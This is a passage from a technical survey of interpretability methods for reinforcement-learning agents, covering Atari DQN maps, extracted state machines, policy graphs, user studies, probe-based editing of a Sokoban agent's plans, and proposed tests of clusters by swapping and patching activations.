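| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

Where several machines tied, the table shows the smallest. Four machines match their agents' scores. The Breakout machine fails because it doesn't press the fire button after clearing the first wall, a situation too rare in the training data for the codes to capture. Comparing scores is a stricter test of fidelity than any the Technion group applied, because the machine has to play the game.

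In the Pong machine, each observation leads to the same next state whatever the current state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the agent doesn't use its memory. The Freeway and Bowling machines have only one observation symbol, so those agents ignore the screen. The Freeway agent goes up at every step.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the merged machines hard to learn from. In Pong and Bowling, frames that a person would see as unrelated led to the same state. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise describes the states and observations as hard to interpret.

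Part of the cause is probably that the transition table is mostly empty. These games were deterministic, so a recording contains few variations. One of the Boxing machines that Danesh and colleagues built had 1,274 states and 1,270 observation symbols, and its next state never depended on the observation. The recording probably filled only about a thousandth of the table's 1.6 million entries. The merging method lets the empty entries take any value, so it can combine unrelated moments that never contradict each other.

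Danesh and colleagues therefore started from the unmerged machines and simplified only the drawing. They replaced each unbranched run of states with a single arrow and combined parallel arrows. This left the decision points, the states where the next state depends on the observation. One Breakout machine had 4 decision points among 2,479 states, and one Space Invaders machine had 102 among 1,700.

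Next, they tested whether the decisions mattered. At each decision point they removed one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and forced the machine to take the most common branch instead. If the score didn't drop, they left the branch out. In all seven Atari games they tried, including Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, they could remove every decision point with no loss of score. This left a fixed sequence of actions that the machine could play without input from the screen.

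The Pong case shows that a branch can be misleading. The ball's starting position differed minutely between odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate routine for each, though either routine won the point. The machine's one decision point depended on the area around the ball and the tips of the paddles, which looks like sensible play. A reader of the earlier Pong machine would have concluded that the agent reacts to the current frame. That describes the machine's table correctly but gives the wrong idea of what the agent needs in order to win.

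In a deterministic game, some fixed sequence of actions always does as well as any policy, so the result partly reflects the setting. The results were different in control tasks with random starts. In Cart-Pole, two decision points remained, and they depended mainly on the pole's speed and angle. In a lunar lander task, 184 of 195 decision points remained. In Atari games with randomness, the machines from different episodes had mostly different states, and no compact graph emerged. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either their method is inadequate or the agents store many separate routines.

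The second possibility matters for the SAMDP too, because the Technion agents made 5% random moves. Clustering always gives 15 to 25 nodes, even if the agent has thousands of unrelated routines and no general plan. Danesh and colleagues used recurrent agents with a different learning algorithm, so their result doesn't carry over directly to DQNs. Their test could be run on an SAMDP if someone attached a way of choosing joystick moves to each skill and then removed exits one at a time.

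In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) add that an agent may act like the extracted machine without working that way internally. The Breakout scores support this, because the compressed network is a different agent, with a weakness that the original did not have.

### Groups with names

Another way to make a graph readable is to choose the terms that describe its nodes before building it. In a predicate policy graph, a person writes yes-or-no statements about the game, called predicates, and all states for which the same predicates are true share a node. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 250 papers up to 2024, Saulières (2025) counts nine methods that explain an opaque agent with a graph. Three of them use predicates, including one by Domenech i Vila and colleagues (2024) for tasks with several agents.

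For Seaquest, three predicates would capture much of the policy: the submarine has a diver, its oxygen is low, and it is at the surface. These give at most eight nodes. The refuelling skill would appear as a path from "diver, low oxygen, under water" to "diver, low oxygen, at the surface" and then to a node with plenty of oxygen. Nobody has to interpret an average screen, and the nodes mean the same thing for every agent, so one could compare the graphs of a DQN and a later agent arrow by arrow.

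These graphs can show only the distinctions that someone thought to encode as predicates. A graph built on the Technion group's tunnel feature, for example, would not have shown the emulator-bug cluster in Breakout. Adding predicates captures more distinctions but soon makes the graph too large to read, since ten binary predicates allow up to 1,024 nodes.

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches. It finds the groups with an algorithm based on decision trees, then describes each group in a sentence. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, so its groups have boundaries that are easy to put into words, such as "the car is left of the valley floor and moving right". *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) extends the method with counterfactuals, which describe what would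 have to change for the agent to behave differently.

Grouping states with a tree works when the state consists of meaningful numbers. The example in McCalmon and colleagues' published code is Mountain-Car, whose state is a position and a speed. A tree that split on the brightness of single Atari pixels would give groups that nobody could usefully describe in a sentence.

### Whether people understand the agent better

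A graph can match the agent closely and still confuse readers. Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed. They also warn against only asking people whether an explanation seems useful, because people may like one that misleads them.

In the *CAPS* experiment, people interpreted trained agents' policies correctly 80% of the time with the CAPS graph and 10% of the time with the next best method. Some of the gap probably reflects how poor the competing explanation was for non-experts, since almost everyone misread it. But the CAPS graph was about as accurate as earlier methods, so the result still suggests that plain-language labels matter a great deal.

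Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) ran a study on Atari games in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that Zahavy and colleagues illustrated their viewer with case studies but never tested it on users. Their method does not use the agent's network. It compresses each game frame into a short code, groups frames that are close in both code and time, and reconstructs a typical picture for each group. Linking the pictures in order gives a path for each agent. Several agents' paths can be shown on one graph, which isn't possible with maps of separate networks' activations.

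The paths came from six agents in the Atari Model Zoo, including a DQN, playing Breakout, Qbert, Amidar, Space Invaders and Boxing. Nine computer scientists without expertise in reinforcement learning watched an animation of one agent and tried to pick the matching path out of six. For each game, they did this once with the abstracted paths and once with full animations. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two in any game.

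Takagi and colleagues take this as a sign that the abstraction keeps the important information. With nine answers on each side, though, the test could detect only a very large difference. If all nine answers had been correct with the full animations, the difference would have been significant only if four or fewer had been correct with the abstracted paths. Takagi and colleagues call the results preliminary.

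The task also has little to do with understanding a policy, since a participant can match a clip to a row of pictures without knowing what the agent is trying to do. One participant ignored the graph, switched the paths on and off and skimmed the pictures. Most of the others used the slider, which shows the pictures in chronological order, more than the graph. Asking people to predict the agent's next move from a new position would have been a better measure of understanding.

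| Method | What it groups | Do the agent's actions count? | Test of fidelity | Tried on | Test with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMDP | Game states, by t-SNE position and V | No | Agreement with the DQN's values; random clusters; links to episode score | Atari | None |
| Abstract Policy Graph | Game states, by action and by features that affect V | Yes, one per node | Important features and later actions, against exact answers | PrereqWorld | In progress in 2019 |
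| Extracted state machine | The agent's memory codes | Yes, one per state | The machine plays the game | Atari and control tasks | None |
| Predicate policy graph | Game states, by answers to chosen questions | Usually as labels on arrows | Varies | Tasks with several agents, among others | Varies |
| CAPS | Game states, by decision-tree clustering | Usually as labels on arrows | Accuracy, comparable to earlier methods | Mountain-Car, among others | 80% correct, against 10% |
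| Abstracted trajectories | Game frames, by appearance and time | No | None against the agent | Atari | Nine people, no significant difference |

Of these methods, only the SAMDP and the extracted machines use what an Atari agent's network computes internally, and nobody has tested how well people understand either one. The methods that people found easier to use or did well with are based on the screen or on named features. An experiment could give one group an SAMDP of the Seaquest agent and another group a graph with the three predicates above, then ask both what the submarine will do next.

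### Clips and written summaries

Saulières lists 13 papers that summarise a policy by selecting short sequences of play instead of building a graph. The best known is HIGHLIGHTS, by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, which looks for states where the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between the highest and lowest action values. In the Pong example, the gap is about zero while the ball is still far off and about 1.6 once a wrong move would lose the point. The algorithm shows each important state along with the states just before and after it.

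A DQN provides these gaps without clustering, so the method would be easy to apply to the Technion recordings. Milani and colleagues object that such clips show extreme moments and don't help a viewer see how the behaviours fit together. A graph shows this better, and one could combine the two by replacing each node's average screen with the most important clip from its cluster.

*From Actions to Words* (2025) works towards summarising policies in prose, the newest form of summary. A large language model can write such a summary if a program first converts the recorded play into structured text. The summary can describe the agent's goals and general strategy, which a viewer would otherwise have to infer from a few clips.

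These summaries have no explicit rule for merging states, so the guarantees above don't apply, and there are no transition probabilities to check. The model may also fill gaps by describing what a sensible player would do. Milani and colleagues warn against plausible explanations that don't reflect how the agent decides, because they create unjustified trust.

Individual statements are easier to check than the summary as a whole. The Seaquest agent would be a good test case, because the recordings show that it never carried more than two divers. One could convert its games to text, ask several language models to summarise them, and count how many statements in each summary agree with the recordings. A model that relied on general knowledge of the game would probably write that the agent collects six divers for the bonus.

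## What a map can and cannot show about how the agent decides

A DQN plays the action with the highest value, so its choice between two moves depends only on the difference between their values. Both values are weighted sums of the same 512 activations. For the moves left and right, subtracting one sum from the other gives

Q(s, left) − Q(s, right) = (w_left − w_right) · x(s) + b_left − b_right

The agent prefers left to right when the Q-value for left minus the Q-value for right is positive. This difference depends only on a state's position along one direction in the activation space, w_left − w_right, where w_left and w_right are the output weights for the two actions. Changes in the activations at right angles to that direction, however large, don't affect the preference. Three directions of this kind determine every choice in a game with four valid actions, and 17 do in a game with 18.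 t-SNE gives these directions no special weight because it uses the overall distance between vectors, most of which may have nothing to do with the choice.

### Neighbours that choose differently

Take three invented states in a game with two moves:

| State | Value of left | Value of right | V | Agent's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.1 | right |
| B | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.1 | left |
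| C | 16.0 | 16.1 | 16.1 | right |

Suppose again that each weight vector has length at most 0.5, so w_left − w_right has length at most 1. The difference between the two action values changes by 0.2 from A to B, so the activation vectors of A and B may be as little as 0.2 apart. Those of A and C must be at least 12 apart, because both action values rise by 6. On a map, A would probably appear beside B and far from C, even though the agent makes the same move in A and C and the opposite move in B.

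t-SNE can sometimes show small differences, because the widths of its bell curves adapt to local density. If thousands of states were identical except for the choice, they could form two islands. In a real game the ball, the enemies and the score digits also change from state to state, and the choice then accounts for only a small part of the distance between neighbours.

The gap between action values is much larger in the 2015 Pong example. Mnih and colleagues report that when the ball is close, the value stays near 0.7 for "up" and falls to −0.9 for "down". In a mirror-image position with the two values exchanged, the difference between them would change by 3.2, so the activation vectors would have to be at least 3.2 apart, sixteen times the minimum for A and B. A map is therefore more likely to separate states where a wrong move loses a point than states where two moves are almost equally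 good.

### How close the values usually are

Actions often have nearly equal values in Atari games. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports results on Seaquest for an agent trained with Double DQN, a revision of DQN that reduces overestimation of action values. Over the states the agent visited, the action gap (the difference between the best and second-best action values) averaged about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15.

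Discounting helps explain why the gap is so small. The agent can usually correct a poor move a fifteenth of a second later. At γ = 0.99, postponing all future reward by one step lowers V by 1%, or 0.15 here, and the average gap is only about a quarter of that. V also rises by about 0.15 at each step without a reward, because the rewards ahead are a step closer. The difference in V between two consecutive frames can therefore exceed the gap between the agent's best and second-best moves.

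The choices a map hides hardly matter one at a time, but their effects can add up. Choosing the second-best action once lowers the expected return by about 0.04, so an agent that always chose it would lose 0.04 at every step. With discounting, the total loss would be 0.04 / (1 − 0.99) = 4, more than a quarter of the average value, provided the values are accurate and the average gap stays the same along the way. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) reports experiments in which changing the Bellman update to widen the gap improved scores significantly.

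Small gaps also make the choice unstable during training. According to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), a single update of the weights in a typical DQN run on Atari changes the preferred action in about 10% of all states. One update barely changes the weights, so maps of the network before and after it, started from the same positions and coloured by V, would probably look almost the same even though the preferred actions differ in about a tenth of the states.

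A plausible reason is that a DQN's hidden layer mostly encodes what all the actions have in common. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) presents a variant, IB-DQN, which raised the gap relative to the average action value in a large majority of games. The paper suggests that IB-DQN need not use most of its capacity to represent a large baseline value shared by every action. If an ordinary DQN does use its capacity that way, the largest differences between its activation vectors will reflect the baseline, and so will the map.

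The dueling network splits after its convolutional layers into two streams of 512 units each. One computes the state's value, V, and the other computes advantages, which describe how much better or worse each action is than the rest. Its developers used saliency maps to test which pixels most affected each stream in Enduro, a racing game. V was sensitive to the horizon, where new cars appear, and to the score, while the advantage of the best action depended more on cars about to collide with the player's. The maps cover two chosen moments, so they are only suggestive. Still, a t-SNE map of the advantage stream alone would show the agent's choices better than a map of both streams together.

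An ordinary DQN has no such stream, but one can subtract V from every action value and run t-SNE on the resulting 4 to 18 numbers. A and C would then have identical coordinates, and B would differ from both.

### What a recording leaves out

The map covers only states the agent reached, so it can't show what happens when the game changes. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Breakout agents on the deterministic game and tested them with "sticky" actions, where the console repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. Scores fell by between 41% and 93%, but the number of active units in the first layer after the convolutions changed by at most four, out of 19 to 26. These agents used PPO and had smaller layers than a DQN, but the result suggests that an agent's internal representation of the game can stay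 largely intact while its play gets much worse.

A map of the last hidden layer also doesn't show how the earlier layers produced its activations. Most of Norton's agents had the same three convolutional layers as the 2015 DQN, but with random weights that stayed fixed during training, so only the later layers learned. Three such agents averaged 18.4, 18.7 and 14.1 in Pong, where a perfect score is 21. Agents in which every layer learned averaged 20.5, 20.6 and 14.4. Random filters can preserve enough information about a simple screen for the later layers to learn to play well, so a well-organised last layer does not imply that the earlier layers have learned to recognise balls and paddles.

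Recorded play also cannot separate things that always occur together. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes a version of Pong in which the opponent's paddle follows the ball. The networks received six numbers giving the positions of the paddles and ball and the ball's velocity. At one setting of the training method, all of them achieved the perfect score of 21. Analysing their connections nevertheless exposed a brittle reliance on the opponent's position, a flaw that Delfosse and colleagues had found in 2024. In every ordinary game, a map of such an agent coloured by the ball's height would look sensible, because the opponent's paddle is at nearly the same height. Moving the opponent's paddle without moving the ball would show which of the two the agent relies on.

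The last gap is that people name clusters by looking at screenshots. They may write "refuelling" or "hiding from ghosts", but any group of similar screens will fit some description. One can test a name by turning it into a rule before looking at new data. For example, "refuelling" could mean that the submarine surfaces with a diver within the next 60 steps. One can then apply the rule to a new recording and count how many states inside and outside the cluster satisfy it.

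### Where maps are useful

A t-SNE map can be made without guessing what the agent has learned, whereas the studies below look for a particular concept in the activations, which someone has to name first. The Breakout map exposed an emulator bug that nobody would have thought to look for. Maps are good for finding repeated situations and odd states, and for choosing which of them to test.

If a map suggests that an agent responds to something, the best test is often simply to change that thing and watch what the agent does.

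### A DQN with explicit clusters

Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, built the clusters into the network instead of looking for them afterwards. They mention saliency maps and t-SNE plots as common tools, but they question the reliability only of saliency methods. Their only other comment on t-SNE is that a Double DQN's states in Ms. Pac-Man are "not easily separable" on the map.

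Their network, i-DQN, compresses each state to a vector of 256 numbers. Every action has a fixed number of keys, which are vectors of the same length, and each key has a fixed value drawn at random between about −25 and 25. The network compares the state with all of an action's keys and gives the most similar ones the most weight. The action's value is the weighted average of the keys' values. If three keys have values of 25, 10 and −5 and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the action's value is 19. Training adjusts the keys, and another part of the network learns to rebuild the screen from the 256 numbers.

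A key is a cluster centre for one action and one expected reward, such as "right, 25". On the t-SNE maps, the keys for a value of 25 lie among states that form well-separated groups. The comparison with Double DQN may not be fair, because showing only one value removes much of the variation in V, and nothing indicates that the Double DQN map is restricted in the same way. The groups also reflect the design, which gives every action its own keys.

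Unlike the map of a DQN, the keys can be turned into pictures. Annasamy and Sycara did this by feeding each key to the part of the network that rebuilds screens. In Ms. Pac-Man, the picture for a given action contained yellow blobs in many places, which they interpreted as positions of Pac-Man that the network had memorised. To test this, they chose actions by comparing the current screen with these pictures and counted how often the choice matched the agent's. It matched at most 31% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing at random among nine actions.

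The true baseline is higher because three of the nine actions made up nearly 65% of the agent's moves. The most common action therefore made up at least a fifth, and a rule that always chose it would agree with the agent at least that often. The pictures explain some of the agent's choices, but only slightly more than this rule would. Annasamy and Sycara suggest that the problem may lie in the pictures, since the reconstruction network never saw the keys during training.

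The direct tests were more convincing. Besides adding the extra pellet that the Ms. Pac-Man agent ignored, the researchers tested a position in Space Invaders. The agent tended to shoot from the far left, which cleared a triangular formation of aliens. When they turned the triangle around, the agent shot from the left again and failed to clear it. These are hand-made examples from agents trained for 10 million console frames, or about two days of play, compared with 38 days for the 2015 DQN. They support the suspicion that the agents memorise, but they don't show how common this is.

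Increasing the weight on rebuilding the screen made i-DQN easier to inspect by giving clearer pictures, but cut its Ms. Pac-Man score roughly in half. We also can't infer what an ordinary DQN does from i-DQN's results, since the two networks compute action values differently.

### Screens made to order

Recordings of an agent's play contain only situations that occurred. To address this, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used 10,000 frames of the agent's play to train a network to compress game frames to 100 numbers and rebuild them. They then adjusted the 100 numbers until the rebuilt screen produced a chosen response in the agent, such as a high value for one action, a low value for all actions, or a large difference between the values of the best and worst actions.

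Rebuilt screens can lose details the agent depends on. An ordinary compression network tends to omit the ball in Pong, since it covers so few pixels. Rupprecht and colleagues gave extra weight to pixels that affect the agent's output, and to whether the agent responds to the rebuilt frame as it does to the original. As a check, they let agents play while seeing only rebuilt frames:

| Game | Real frames | Frames from an ordinary compression network | Frames from the full method |
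|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14 | −8 | 14 |
| Atlantis | 108 | 95 | 109 |
| Q*bert | 64 | 26 | 31 |

In Pong and Atlantis the agent lost nothing. In Q*bert it lost half its score, so conclusions from generated Q*bert screens deserve less trust.

Screens like these showed that the Seaquest agent had not learned to surface. Going up is the only sensible move when the oxygen is almost gone, but screens with low oxygen appeared whichever action the researchers wanted the agent to favour. Its discount factor was 0.95, which halves the weight of a reward about every 14 steps, compared with every 69 steps for the 2015 DQN. This shorter horizon may partly explain why the agent neglected oxygen.

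Their driving simulator experiment shows more clearly why visited states aren't enough. They trained an agent among pedestrians who crossed only when it was safe, then generated screens where the agent expected a low return. The screens showed cars, intersections and traffic lights, but never an imminent collision with a person. When the researchers introduced distracted pedestrians, the agent ran them over.

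The missing collisions don't prove the flaw by themselves, because the generator had also seen only safe crossings and might have been unable to draw anything else. Rupprecht and colleagues partly address this by showing that in 73% of generated samples, more than a fifth of the pixels differed clearly from the closest training frame. But a sample with different pixels may not show a new situation, or may show one that the game never allows. The drive among distracted pedestrians settled whether the flaw was real.

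### Reading and editing a Sokoban agent's plan

Other researchers change the activations instead of the screen. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent plans ahead even if it was never given a model of its game. The game was Sokoban, in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network has three recurrent layers that keep a memory between moves, and each layer has 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board.

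The first step was to define what to look for, using two labels for each square. One gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't. The other gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. A program computes both labels from the rest of the game, so no one has to judge screenshots.

They then trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict the labels from the 32 numbers for each square. The probes had only 160 parameters, so they had little capacity to learn to play Sokoban themselves. After training on 3,000 games, they predicted the labels in 1,000 new games far better than probes that received the board itself. The published DQN maps lack this comparison with raw input. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions improved with each round of computation,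 as they would if the agent were refining a plan.

The last step was to edit the plan. Each probe has a weight vector for every label, and adding the vector for "never" to a square's 32 numbers pushes the network to treat that square as one it won't use. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type and repeated the test with five probes and with five sets of random vectors of similar length:

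| Layer | Agent's own route: probe | Agent's own route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often. In layer 3, the standard deviation of 38 points on the agent's own route means at least one of the five sets succeeded in more than 60% of levels. Almost any disturbance of the short route may send the agent down the only other one. Without the random vectors as a control, the 56% success rate for the box's route in layer 1 would look much better than it is.

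This is much stronger evidence than a map gives, because the researchers predicted which way the agent would go and then made it go there. But the levels were hand-made and the main results come from one agent, though the researchers also found evidence of planning in a different type of network. They also had to guess the right labels beforehand, and a map could help with that.

The same two steps would suit the Breakout tunnel. One could use a DQN's third convolutional layer, a 7 by 7 grid with 64 numbers in each cell, because the last hidden layer has no spatial positions. One could train a probe on each cell to predict whether the agent will soon clear a column of bricks there, then add the probe's vector to the cells on the right side of the wall. If the agent then tunneled on the right, that would be good evidence that the network represents where it will dig. If it still tunneled on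 the left, the representation might lie elsewhere, or the agent might just have a habit of digging there.

### Other interventions on game players

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reports that Jenner and colleagues (2024) used the same combination on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. They used a linear probe to read the best move several turns ahead from its network, and replacing the relevant activations showed that the engine depended on them in certain positions. The 2026 paper also describes a Sokoban study that predicted a recurrent network's actions about 50 steps in advance and steered the network by editing its memory. The paper itself studies networks that plan delivery routes, where the probe has to rank the possible next stops because the list changes from problem to problem.

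*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studies a Sokoban network and identifies channels, or sets of units that repeat across the board, that become active along the path where the agent will push a box. It then examines the filters that lengthen these paths step by step. A map of a single layer cannot give this kind of explanation because it does not show how one layer's activity produces the next layer's.

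Another approach is to change the architecture so that the weights are readable. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) does this for a maze-solving agent. Many directions in the agent's last layer affected its choice of action, one much more strongly than the rest. The agent could still solve mazes when the researchers removed all the others, so its ability to solve mazes depended on a tiny part of what a map of that layer could show. When they kept only the strongest filters for each channel in an earlier layer, the agent still solved the maze but made some wrong turns.

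Sparse autoencoders offer a compromise between mapping everything and testing one chosen concept. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a list of features, most of them zero, and must rebuild the original vector from that list. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies one to an agent that puts shapes into buckets according to rules. The network must also predict the agent's preferences among actions from the same features. This requirement would be useful for DQNs because it keeps the features from losing the small differences that decide between moves. To measure how precisely each feature matches a human concept, the researchers count how often the concept applies when the feature is active.

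### Testing a cluster

The cheapest test of a cluster on a DQN map is whether its states agree on the action. The recordings contain every action value, so one can find the preferred action in each state and ignore the 5% of random moves. The clusters should then predict that action better than a rule that always names the most common one. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses a suitable measure called recovery:

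recovery = (accuracy − accuracy of always naming the most common answer) / (1 − accuracy of always naming the most common answer)

If the agent moves left in 35% of all states, and guessing the most common action in each cluster is right 40% of the time, the recovery is only 0.08. This would show that the phase of play does not explain the agent's move. The clusters could still be useful, since large clusters are bound to mix actions.

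A more drastic test is to replace every activation vector in a cluster with the cluster's average and let the agent play on. Because the output layer is linear, the action values of the average vector are the averages of the action values, so the agent would repeat a single action for as long as it stayed in the cluster. In Breakout, the paddle would drift to one side and miss the ball. A collapse in the score would show only that the cluster contains more than one decision, which the first test shows with less work. The replacement is more useful for small clusters, where the score shows how much the discarded differences matter. Since t-SNE has no formula for placing new points, one would assign each new state to the cluster with the nearest average, measured in the original 512 numbers.

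Swapping averages between clusters is more informative. One subtracts the average of cluster i from a state's vector and adds the average of cluster j, which keeps whatever is particular to that state. The new action values follow directly:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + (average of Q(·, a) in j) − (average of Q(·, a) in i)

Here is an invented example for a Seaquest submarine near the surface:

| | Up | Fire | Agent's move |
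|---|---|---|---|
| Average without a diver | 9.0 | 9.8 | |
| Average with a diver | 10.5 | 10.2 | |
| One state without a diver | 8.9 | 9.9 | fire |
| The same state after the swap | 10.4 | 10.3 | up |

The swap raises the value of "up" by 1.5 and that of "fire" by only 0.4, so the agent surfaces. If both had risen by 1.0, the clusters would differ in value and would still appear apart on the map, but the agent's move would not change. All this can be computed from the recorded action values without running the network.

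Editing the last hidden layer is convenient, but the output weights determine the edit's entire effect, so it shows nothing about how the network recognised the diver. Learning that requires intervening in earlier layers with activation patching. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as copying an internal state from one run into another and measuring how much of the original behaviour returns. Patching works best when the two inputs differ in a controlled way. For Seaquest, they could be the same four frames with and without the diver shown in the submarine's display.

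Suppose that the Q-value of "up" is 0.3 higher than that of "fire" with the diver present and 0.8 lower without it. We copy the activations of a few cells of the third convolutional layer from the run with the diver into the run without it. If "up" is now only 0.25 lower, the patch has restored half of the difference, since (0.8 − 0.25) / (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.5. Repeating this for each of the layer's 49 cells would show where in the layer the network holds the information about the diver.

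Patches can also mislead, because they may change several correlated facts at once or produce activations that never occur in play. For example, swapping cluster averages can make some activations negative, which a rectifier unit never outputs. A control edit helps with both problems. *When Does Reward Teach State?* compares each edit with one of equal length in a random direction, much as Bush and colleagues did.

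A removal test also has to leave some units in place. When Norton switched off the active units in the first layer after the convolutions, all six Pong agents fell to −21, the worst possible score. But in the three agents that had trained all their layers, all 64 units were active, so the test removed the whole layer. The later layers receive information from the screen only through that layer, so these agents were bound to collapse. Removing one unit or direction at a time, and the same number of random ones for comparison, would have distinguished the important units from the rest.

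Finally, one would have to repeat the tests with other random seeds. Rerunning t-SNE and K-means with new seeds takes little compute and shows whether a cluster depends on the starting positions. Retraining with a new seed takes 50 million frames each time, but it is the only way to learn whether a finding holds for DQNs in general or only for one network. In Norton's experiment, three Pong agents with the same training recipe but different random convolutional layers ended up with 5, 7 and 11 active units. One can't compare the clusters of separately trained networks point by point, but one can compare the test results, such as whether the swap makes the submarine surface in all of them.
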